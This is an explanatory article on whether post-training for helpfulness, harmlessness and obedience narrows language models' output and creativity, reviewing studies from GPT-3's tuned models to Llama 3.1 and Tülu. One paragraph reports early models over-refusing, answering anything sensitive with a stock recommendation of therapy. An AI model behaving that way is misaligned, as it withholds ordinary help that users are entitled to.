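# Does training AI models to be helpful, harmless and obedient to instructions limit their creativity?

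## The three training objectives and what counts as creative

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. In *post-training*, its developers turn it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Many researchers and writers think post-training makes a model's stories and ideas conventional, and that training toward some other goal would yield more original work. This claim is hard to test because it combines several training methods, several goals and more than one meaning of "creative".

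### From base model to assistant

A *base model*, which has been through pretraining but no further training, continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (Lambert, 2025), gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant with the same pretraining, answered in two sentences and stopped.

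The first step in turning a base model into an assistant is usually *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the base model to predict those answers piece by piece. The training works the same way as pretraining but uses much more carefully chosen text. The model learns the question-and-answer format and the style of whoever wrote the answers.

Writing good answers is slow, while picking the better of two takes a moment. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) makes use of this. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

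$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $d$ is the first answer's lead in score. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a one-point lead for the first answer gives about 73 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

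The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward the answers that score well. The full objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training, which gives every possible answer a probability. The first part is the model's average score, over prompts from a training set $D$ and answers that the model writes. The second part is the *KL penalty*. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model has moved from that copy. It grows when the model often gives answers that the copy would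 rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the copy even when moving further would raise its score.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's outputs within the range where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since without it the model could settle on single high-scoring answers. This loss of variety, in which a model keeps giving a few typical answers when many good ones are possible, is usually called *mode collapse*.

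How strong the pressure is can be worked out, since the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal model multiplies each answer's old probability by an exponential of the score. ($Z(x)$ only rescales the results so that they sum to one.) Suppose the reference model writes two poems equally often, and 70 per cent of raters prefer the first. By Bradley-Terry, their scores differ by about 0.85. With $\beta$ at 1, the ideal model writes the first poem 70 per cent of the time, matching the split among raters. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it writes the first poem about 4,800 times for every appearance of the second, even though 30 per cent of raters preferred the second. A low $\beta$ amplifies any slight preference among raters in the same way, such as a preference for familiar wording. If the two scores are equal,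 the ideal model keeps the old proportions whatever the value of $\beta$.

Real training runs don't reach this optimum, and the scale of the scores differs between projects, so the arithmetic gives the direction of the pressure and not its size in any actual product. Still, developers often set the penalty very low. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a coefficient of 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty altogether. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a recent family of open models, has none, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

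RLHF is expensive and often unstable, and *direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution above around to express the score in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Developers can then train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Each step raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, relative to the reference model. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the calculation for the two poems applies to it as well.

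The newest stage is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which Lambert and colleagues introduced under that name in *Tulu 3* (2024). A program replaces the raters. When the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, for example, it gets a reward of 1 if the program finds 77 in its answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. No program can check a poem in this way, so RLVR can affect creative writing only indirectly, by changing a model that is also used for it.

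Only measurements at each stage can show which one narrows a model's answers most. SFT penalises a model for giving low probability to any answer in its training set, so, as Lambert explains, it tends to spread the model across all the kinds of answer there. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model itself writes, so a model can score well by settling on one good kind of answer and neglecting the rest. This suggests that reinforcement learning narrows the model more. But SFT can spread a model only over the answers in its data, and if those came from a few sources, a model that copies them faithfully will be narrow too.

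Training recipes have also changed. The Tülu 3 developers used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and then about ten thousand RLVR prompts. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models (more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then merging their skills into one model. Results from a model trained in three simple stages may not apply to models trained this way.

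### Where the objectives come from

A goal such as helpfulness enters training through the data, not the formulas. It is set by the example answers and by the criterion raters use when they compare two replies.

The best-known statement of the goal comes from the AI company Anthropic. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, defined an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful system makes a clear attempt at the task, "as concisely and efficiently as possible", and asks for details when it needs them. That standard makes sense for a tax question but is odd for a novel. A harmless system avoids offence and discrimination, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts and takes care with sensitive advice. Askell, Bai and colleagues called these criteria subjective and expected them to conflict. In arguments about creativity,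 the third objective suspected of limiting it is usually obedience to instructions rather than honesty.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI wrote the founding paper on instruction-following, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They wanted the base model GPT-3 to act on its user's intentions. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for SFT and then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it for reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, which produced InstructGPT. In 85 per cent of comparisons, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's.

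Creative requests were a large part of this work. Open-ended generation made up 45.6 per cent of the prompts and brainstorming another 11.2 per cent. One sample prompt was a request for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. From the start, therefore, raters judged fiction as a service to a customer, by the same procedure as summaries and factual answers.

Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained for helpfulness and harmlessness and gathered separate data for each. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply, which training then treated as the worse one. The two goals conflicted so strongly that a reward model that had learned mainly one did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. Training on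 a mixture of both datasets solved the problem, but it also combined the two goals into a single score.

That single score makes the objectives hard to tell apart afterwards. When a model trained this way writes a bland story, nobody can tell from its reward which objective made it bland. Raters also mix the objectives before that score exists. Ouyang's contractors put helpfulness first during training, but they also considered truthfulness and possible harm in the same ranking. Bai's crowdworkers were told that "lying isn't helpful", which put some honesty into the helpfulness data. Following instructions is also a large part of what people mean by helpfulness.

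The effects of individual objectives are rarely visible separately, but in one early case harmlessness training produced a stock reply and helpfulness training helped to remove it. Many of the first models that Bai and colleagues trained gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. The researchers attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A flat refusal is easy to learn and already scores well on harmlessness. The data also never showed what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request might look like, because workers had picked out the worse replies. Part of the solution was to use a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

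A cleaner way to separate them is to train one model on helpfulness data alone and another on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, describes such a pair. If the fiction of two such models differed and their training was otherwise the same, that would suggest harmlessness training was the cause.

### Creativity, variety and quality

Psychologists commonly define creative work as both new and valuable. A string of random letters is almost certainly new but has no value, and a perfect copy of a famous sonnet is valuable but not new, so neither counts as creative.

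The definition applies to single works, while much of the research on language models concerns sets of works. Suppose a model answers every request for a poem with the same excellent poem, and nobody had written anything like it before. The poem has high *quality* and high *originality*, which is how far a single work departs from what already exists or what a reader would expect. But the model's *output diversity*, the amount by which its answers differ from one another, is zero. This isn't a problem for the first person who reads the poem, but it is for a magazine editor who receives it from two hundred contributors.

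A model that recites a different Shakespeare sonnet each time would produce diverse, superb writing for the first 154 requests, but none of it would be original. So a measured fall in diversity doesn't by itself show that any single story became less original, and restoring the diversity wouldn't by itself make a story more original.

Diversity is the easiest of the three to measure. The oldest measure is *entropy*, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible answer. It is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers. A model that names a story's hero by choosing evenly among ten names has an effective number of ten. If it picks one name 91 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time, all ten names remain possible, but the effective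 number falls to about 1.6.

Entropy suits names and dice rolls but works badly for whole texts, because two stories that differ by a comma count as two distinct answers. Researchers instead compare texts using *sentence embeddings*. A separate network turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, computed the average similarity between pairs of answers to the same prompt, and subtracted it from one. A result of 0 means that the answers are all alike by this measure, and values near 1 mean that they have little in common. Kirk and colleagues also measured diversity across prompts, taking one answer from each. The two kinds of diversity can differ, because a model may offer 16 different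 plots for one prompt and still tell every story in the same voice.

The *Vendi score* combines both ideas. Friedman and Dieng, who proposed it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), took from ecology the notion of an effective number, here the number of completely dissimilar items that would be as diverse as the sample. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) sets out the calculation. One first fills a table with the similarity of every answer to every other, then divides it by the sum of its diagonal. The table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ (numbers that summarise how its contents fall into independent directions) then add up to one, as probabilities do, and the score is

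$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Sixteen copies of one poem score 1, and sixteen completely unrelated poems score 16. Two copies each of two completely unrelated poems score 2. Poems that are partly alike can get a fractional score, so two poems with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4.

All of these measures compare a model's answers with each other, not with existing books, so they don't measure originality. They don't measure quality either, and mistakes can even raise the scores, since there are more ways to be wrong than right. Karouzos and colleagues address this by computing diversity twice, once over all answers and once over only the correct ones. This works for mathematics and code, but fiction has no correct answers, so researchers must rely on human or automatic judges, whose own preferences affect the results.

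The numbers also depend on a sampling setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. A lower temperature generally makes any model's output look more uniform. Kirk and colleagues set it to 1 and Karouzos and colleagues to 0.6, so comparisons within one study mean more than comparisons between studies.

### Four claims in one

With these distinctions in hand, the complaint about post-training splits into four claims. A person can accept some of them and reject others.

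1. **Post-training narrows output.** To test this, give the same prompts to a base model and to the *aligned model* that developers made from it (the model after training for helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction-following), and measure how varied the answers are. Bai and colleagues remarked in 2022 that models after reinforcement learning typically have "much narrower, lower-entropy output distributions". The main trap is that base models wander off the subject, and a digression into gambling law counts as variety.

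2. **The three objectives cause the narrowing.** This is a stronger claim than the first. The exponential in the RLHF solution concentrates a model on whatever earns the highest score, and a reward for sheer strangeness would concentrate it too, on the strangest answers. Narrow example answers could do the same without any reward. To convict helpfulness, harmlessness or obedience, one needs a comparison in which the objective changes and the method stays fixed.

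3. **What is lost is creative ability, and not only errors.** A model that stops giving wrong answers becomes less varied at no cost to anyone. Even where good answers disappear, the ability to produce them may survive. Lambert describes a view of post-training as *elicitation*, the drawing out of what a base model can already do, though he thinks it fits light training better than the heavy kind now common. If training mostly selects among existing behaviours, a different prompt or a little further training might bring the missing ones back.

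4. **Other objectives would do better.** Only training a model toward something else can show this, and the result has to hold up on quality as well as variety. The claim is partly independent of the other three. Every workable objective might narrow a model about as much as helpfulness does, in which case the complaint would be accurate and there would be no remedy in changing the goal. Or a reward for originality might improve a model's stories even though helpfulness had never been what held them back.

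## GPT-3's tuned models, 2022 to 2024: the first evidence and a mistaken cause

Users noticed the narrowing before researchers measured it. In 2022 OpenAI sold access to davinci, the base model of GPT-3, alongside versions tuned to follow instructions. Anyone with an account could give the same prompt to both and compare the probabilities they assigned to the next word. That November a pseudonymous writer called janus, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, published such comparisons on the forum LessWrong. The post, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models but mistakenly attributed the narrowing to RLHF.

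### Random numbers and wedding parties

Most of the comparisons were between the base model, davinci, and a tuned model called text-davinci-002. When janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it gave almost the same reply each time, even at a temperature of 1. The reply was that there is no one answer and that it is up to the individual. Davinci's replies varied much more. Text-davinci-002 often assigned a probability above 99 per cent to a single next word.

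Some of this certainty is desirable. A model that gives a statement an 80 per cent chance of being true should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times in five. But the tuned model was just as rigid when asked for a random number, where no answer is best, and it is hard to believe that any rater wanted that. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, the tuned model's favourite was usually 97, 33 or 42, at a probability anywhere from about 10 to 70 per cent. When the prompt attributed the number to a fair die, it favoured the highest face.

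janus tested whether a higher temperature would restore the variety, using the question about bugs. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before the opinion changed. janus also changed sentences partway through an answer and let the model continue. The answer usually returned to the same ending, once word for word. janus called such endings *attractors* and found none in the base model.

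Changing the prompt sometimes worked when changing the temperature had not. When the prompt imitated a session with the programming language Python, text-davinci-002 chose numbers more evenly than davinci did. When asked what the letters of the alphabet look like, it kept combining the same few rectangles and lines, but its descriptions became fairly accurate once the prompt included examples that each took a different approach. In these cases at least, the model still had the ability after tuning, but some prompts no longer brought it out.

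The post's strangest example came from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Researchers there had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its continuations ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Usually the story got there by plausible steps, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party. This is an anecdote, and the researchers had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, but it fits the mathematics of RLHF. If weddings score highest for cheerfulness however a story begins, every story should end in one, and because the reward model scores each story separately, it doesn't penalise repetition across stories. The objective here was cheerfulness, however, so the case shows what reinforcement learning can do with a crude score but is little evidence about the effects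 of training for helpfulness, harmlessness or obedience.

Poetry provided an example closer to ordinary use. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who had experimented with GPT-3's verse, was at first impressed by ChatGPT's long stretches of flawless rhyme. After reading more of them, Gwern concluded that it could write hardly anything else. It produced regular rhymed stanzas with a vaguely positive ending, even when the user explicitly asked for something different. Gwern cited an experiment in which researchers asked GPT models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who is famous for unrhymed verse. When the prompt included seventeen of his poems, only about a quarter of the results departed from rhymed, regular stanzas. *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern's later overview, still lists the refusal to write unrhymed poetry among the side effects of post-training.

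Gwern's explanation was that anyone literate can tell whether a poem rhymes, while unrhymed verse is harder to judge, so raters probably rewarded rhyme. The model then kept to rhymes it had memorised. On this account, it seemed skilled partly because it used only safe rhymes and so never missed one. Gwern thought Anthropic's Claude, which had also been through reinforcement learning, was very good at poetry and at imitating styles, and suggested that this was because its training relied on written principles that are neutral about rhyme. Nobody had tested either explanation, but together they imply that the cause was the raters' preferences rather than the reinforcement learning algorithm.

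### The correction

Later in November 2022, janus added a correction to the top of the post, after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. Over several months, janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and none of them had objected. OpenAI's documentation encouraged the mistake by grouping the model with InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues had trained with RLHF. So did the theoretical reasons to expect more narrowing from reinforcement learning than from imitation.

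The actual method, called *FeedME*, was a form of supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI trained the model on answers that people had written and on model-written answers that raters had scored seven out of seven.

FeedME can still narrow a model, because the selection happens before training. If a model imitates only the samples that pass a filter, the probability of each answer becomes

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)\; q(x,y)$$

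where $q(x,y)$ is the chance that raters give answer $y$ the top score. Suppose a model writes a rhymed and an unrhymed poem equally often, and 30 per cent of the rhymed ones get a seven but only 10 per cent of the unrhymed ones. After training, three poems in four will rhyme. If the new model writes the samples for another round, the share rises to 90 per cent, and after a third round to about 96. The pressure is gentler than the exponential in RLHF with a small $\beta$, but it points the same way and it accumulates.

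According to OpenAI's Jan Leike, the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied habits that reinforcement learning had created. OpenAI didn't disclose enough to settle this. The correction therefore removed the evidence against RLHF but didn't rule it out as a cause.

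The names of these models are easy to confuse, and several later studies depend on them.

| Model | Training |
|---|---|
| davinci | The original GPT-3 base model |
| code-davinci-002 | A later base model, pretrained on text and code |
| davinci-instruct-beta | An early GPT-3 model with instruction tuning but no RLHF |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 plus FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 plus supervised fine-tuning and RLHF |
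| gpt-3.5-turbo | A later model with further tuning for conversation |

As the table shows, davinci was not the base of text-davinci-002, so janus's comparisons mixed changes in pretraining and post-training. This probably matters little for random numbers, because janus found that code-davinci-002 gave predictions very similar to davinci's.

### Is the next word the right thing to measure?

Text-davinci-003 made it possible to test RLHF directly, and researchers at Conjecture published the results in March 2023 in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023). They measured the entropy of each model's choice of number on four prompts. Two were janus's, a plain question and a conversation with an assistant, and two were new ones that imitated a Python session and a command line. The fixation on 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003. Across the four prompts, the base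 model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned ones. On a fifth prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy of the three.

They also repeated a fiction test. janus had asked text-davinci-002 to continue a story narrated by a lawyer whom a chatbot had hired, and the narrator kept walking out just as the plot began. The researchers gave the same opening to the untuned davinci at a temperature of 0.3. In six of ten continuations the narrator also walked out at that point, and three more continuations repeated themselves endlessly. That temperature is low enough to make any model repetitive, but the result still weakens the story as evidence against tuning.

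The post suggested that the KL penalty protects the entropy of RLHF models, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. This would work only if the penalty were stronger than developers often make it, and even then the penalty would protect only the variety that remains after supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers acknowledged that they had tried few prompts and that OpenAI's interface gave them probabilities for only some of the possible numbers. They first used davinci as the base model, then replaced it with code-davinci-002 after readers objected. They also noted that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published after they wrote the post, showed an RLHF model with lower entropy on some tasks.

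Gwern raised a more basic objection in the comments. The wedding-party model could end every story at a wedding and still have high next-word entropy, because there are many ways to word the events leading up to it. Gwern had spent an evening writing Japanese-style verse with both tuned models and found that text-davinci-002 varied its topics and forms easily, while text-davinci-003 produced only greeting-card sentiment. That impression was the opposite of the result for random numbers. Gwern proposed comparing whole texts by their embeddings instead. One of the researchers replied that they had tried this and given up, because the embeddings put similar completions far apart.

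Both sides could be right about what they observed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* trained a series of models under controlled conditions. It distinguished the diversity of next-word predictions from the diversity of finished outputs, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### Controlled comparisons

Kirk and colleagues made the first rigorous comparison of whole outputs, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. They trained their own models, so they knew what had gone into each one. They started with LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, and taught it to summarise Reddit posts through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and used it for RLHF.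 In a third method, *best-of-N*, the SFT model wrote 16 summaries and the reward model picked one, with no further training.

Besides comparing embeddings, Kirk and colleagues counted distinct short sequences of words and used another model to check how often sentences from different summaries contradicted each other. When they sampled many summaries of the same post, the RLHF model's were much less varied than the SFT model's in wording and meaning, but the contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference. The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also less varied, but the gap was much smaller. Best-of-N summaries of different posts were at least as varied as the SFT model's in wording and meaning, even though the same reward model had chosen them. The reward model's preferences alone therefore can't explain the sameness across posts, and some of it must come from training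 the model to satisfy those preferences.

RLHF also improved performance. GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's summaries above the human reference more often than it did the SFT model's, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which were not in the fine-tuning data. In instruction-following, the RLHF model's advantage was largest on unfamiliar requests with several linked steps. Kirk and colleagues concluded that current methods involve a tradeoff between diversity and performance on new inputs, and that supervised fine-tuning may be the better choice for uses such as story generation.

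That advice goes further than their evidence. A summary has to stick to its source, so a loss of variety there may be harmless or even useful. Instruction-following is closer to what an assistant does when asked for a story, and on that task their initial experiments showed no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspected a problem with their measures, which suit short texts and are affected by length, because the RLHF model wrote longer answers. The training data may also have contributed. Kirk and colleagues used existing models for this task, and the SFT model had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003. If RLHF had already narrowed those answers, the SFT model would have learned the same narrow range, leaving less diversity for further RLHF to remove.

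Kirk and colleagues trained summarisation models with KL coefficients from 0.01 to 1, and found that both performance and diversity fell as the penalty grew. This contradicts the simple theory that a larger penalty preserves more variety. They offered no explanation, but the result makes it harder to believe that the penalty preserved the variety in text-davinci-003's random numbers.

Kirk and colleagues didn't compare either model with the base model. Padmakumar and He (2023) included a base model in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, which studied people writing with a model's help. They hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten questions, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer composed one essay alone, one with the base model davinci and one with the tuned model text-davinci-003. The models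 offered five continuations whenever the writer pressed a key, and the writer could accept one, edit it or ignore them.

The writers used the two models in much the same way. With each, they accepted a suggestion about 70 per cent of the times they asked for one, and the model supplied roughly a third of the text. To compare the essays, Padmakumar and He reduced each one to a list of key points and measured its average overlap with the other essays on the same question, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with davinci and 0.166 with text-davinci-003. Only the increase from writing alone to text-davinci-003 was statistically significant. This increase of about 8 per cent is small, but the model wrote only about a third of the words.

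Keystroke records showed that the tuned model, text-davinci-003, made the essays more similar through the text it added, while the words people typed themselves stayed as varied as before. Its five suggestions overlapped nearly twice as much as davinci's (0.20 against 0.11), and its contributions to different essays were more alike. Padmakumar and He warned that people's own writing might become less varied with repeated use. The study also does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because text-davinci-003 differs from davinci in its pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as well.

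The last of these studies, Hamilton's *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), tested fiction. Hamilton generated 4,374 stories, 1,458 each with davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The prompts asked for a story, a folktale or a political allegory, and varied the intended audience and the imagined author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. If a model can imitate different authors, its stories should change with these descriptions.

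Hamilton ran a program that groups texts by shared vocabulary. It found no coherent topic in most stories from the two older models. The stories from gpt-3.5-turbo fell into recurring groups, including one whose typical words were "kofi, tree, village, man", and the names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred whatever author the prompt described. Hamilton suspected that too much alignment training was the cause. But text-davinci-003 had also been through RLHF and didn't show the same repetition, so whether a model had RLHF can't explain the difference. The repetition appeared in gpt-3.5-turbo, a later model that OpenAI tuned for conversation by methods it did not fully disclose. The program may also have failed to group the older models' stories partly because they were less coherent, and Hamilton tested no base model. Repetition also appeared in later models. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*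 (2026) found that 88.3 per cent of 20,000 stories from four newer models contained at least one of eleven recurring words.

Training on selected answers can narrow a model's output even without reinforcement learning, as text-davinci-002 showed, and reinforcement learning can narrow it further, as the summaries showed. Both methods depend on human ratings, which is one reason to suspect the raters' preferences, but both also depend on example answers that may have had little variety to begin with. To separate these causes, researchers needed a model whose developers had released every stage of training along with the data, as Olmo 3's later did.

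## Random numbers, games and short poems: one base model with and without alignment

Meta's Llama 3.1 allowed a cleaner comparison than GPT-3 had. Anyone can download the base model, and the Tülu 3 developers turned it into an assistant using a published recipe, releasing a model after each stage. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base model with four aligned versions. Three are Tülu models, one trained with SFT, one with SFT and DPO, and the finished assistant with SFT, DPO and RLVR. The fourth is Meta's own assistant, Llama-Instruct. All five share the same pretraining, so any difference between them comes from post-training or from how the researchers prompted them.

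West and Potts chose tasks where a good answer has to be hard to predict: generating random numbers, playing two games and, more controversially, writing poems. Most benchmarks instead have one correct answer per question, which a good model gives every time.

### Sevens and missing repetitions

The first task resembled the one janus had given GPT-3's tuned models. West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. An unbiased source would give each of the eleven numbers about 136 times. The base model came fairly close, though 7 was already its most frequent answer. All four aligned versions strongly favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The aligned models' chi-squared statistics, which measure how far the actual counts are from the expected ones, were roughly at least ten times the base model's. The SFT version was the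 least biased of the four.

People also tend to say 7 when asked for a random number. The base model probably learned a mild preference for 7 from human text, and post-training amplified it. The models with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) spread their answers less evenly than those with 8 billion, and so did the larger base model.

West and Potts tested whether a higher temperature would make the smaller aligned models choose as evenly as the base model. They raised it until each aligned model's next-word entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The aligned models still chose less evenly, and much of the added randomness went into text that wasn't a number from 0 to 10.

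Next, they asked for ten random numbers in a single answer. The counts became much more even, and at 70 billion parameters the three Tülu models used the eleven numbers more equally than the base model did. But the sequences weren't random, because the aligned models avoided repeating themselves. The chance that ten independent draws from eleven numbers contain no repetition is

$$\frac{11 \times 10 \times 9 \times \cdots \times 2}{11^{10}} \approx 0.0015$$

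or about one in 650. The most common number of repetitions in truly random sequences is three. It was also three for both base models, while for every aligned model it was zero. People who try to write random sequences avoid repetition in the same way. Equal counts therefore gave a misleading picture.

### Why a predictable player loses

Software can supply random numbers whenever someone needs them, so a bias toward 7 matters little in itself. In rock-paper-scissors, however, an opponent can exploit predictable play. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this will always play paper. Over 100 rounds, the player will on average lose 50 with rock, tie 25 with paper and win 25 with scissors, for a net score of −25. A player who always chooses rock will score −100. Only a player who chooses each move a third of the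 time, independently of earlier rounds, cannot be exploited, and that player's expected score is zero. Game theorists call a plan that assigns probabilities to moves a *mixed strategy*.

West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could read the model's next-word probabilities and played whatever beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives wins minus losses as a percentage of rounds, with model sizes in billions of parameters. A perfectly random hider wins six rounds in seven, for a score of 71.4.

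| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Finished Tülu | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

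The base model did best in every column, though it too was far from random. Among the Tülu stages, SFT hurt performance most in hide-and-seek and DPO hurt it most in rock-paper-scissors, while RLVR changed little in most columns. No single stage caused the whole decline, which fits the mixed evidence from GPT-3's tuned models.

In rock-paper-scissors, the base model usually gave its most likely move a probability of about one half. The larger Llama-Instruct gave one move a probability close to 1 in some rounds. Every aligned model was also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, another pattern common among people.

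Newer models have similar trouble. *Failure to Mix* (2025) describes a game in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the right mixed strategy in their reasoning but failed to carry it out.

### The poetry contest

For the poems, West and Potts used only the 70-billion-parameter models, because the smaller ones were worse at the task. They asked for four-line poems on everyday topics. The contest compared the base model, Llama-Instruct and the finished Tülu on four topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Each model entered five poems per topic, so fifteen poems competed on each one.

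Crowdworkers compared random pairs of poems. Some chose the more original poem, others the more pleasant one, and others the one they preferred. West and Potts kept these tasks separate so that one question wouldn't influence the answers to another. With four topics and three criteria, they collected 60 comparisons for each combination of topic and criterion, or 720 in all. They turned the comparisons into rankings using a variant of the Bradley-Terry model, the formula behind reward models.

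The base model's poems won all four contests for originality, none for pleasantness and one for preference. The finished Tülu won two for pleasantness and two for preference, and Llama-Instruct won two for pleasantness and one for preference. Across the contests, the preference ranking had an average correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. West and Potts suggest that raters' taste for pleasant writing may explain the aligned models' style.

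Three of Llama-Instruct's five coffee poems open with the line "Rich aroma fills the air", and all five of its sleep poems begin with the word "Softly". One of the base model's coffee poems is about a drop of poison and unrequited love. The poem that won for originality, also from the base model, is about adenosine, receptors and synapses.

The base model's winning poem about sleep is harder to call original. It begins "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power" and continues in the style of nineteenth-century verse, which makes it pastiche when compared with published poetry. But ten of its fourteen competitors came from the two aligned models, and it stood out next to five poems that began with "Softly." The raters could judge only whether a poem seemed unusual to them, because they had no way to check how far it departed from existing poetry.

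The contest was also small. With 60 comparisons among fifteen poems, each poem appeared in eight on average, so its exact rank is uncertain. If all fifteen poems had an equal chance in every contest, the base model would win all four originality contests about once in 81 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation for those wins. It would also win none of the four pleasantness contests about one time in five, so its failure to win any is weak evidence by itself. A correlation of −0.08 over so few poems is indistinguishable from zero. It suggests that originality did little to win raters over, not that they disliked it.

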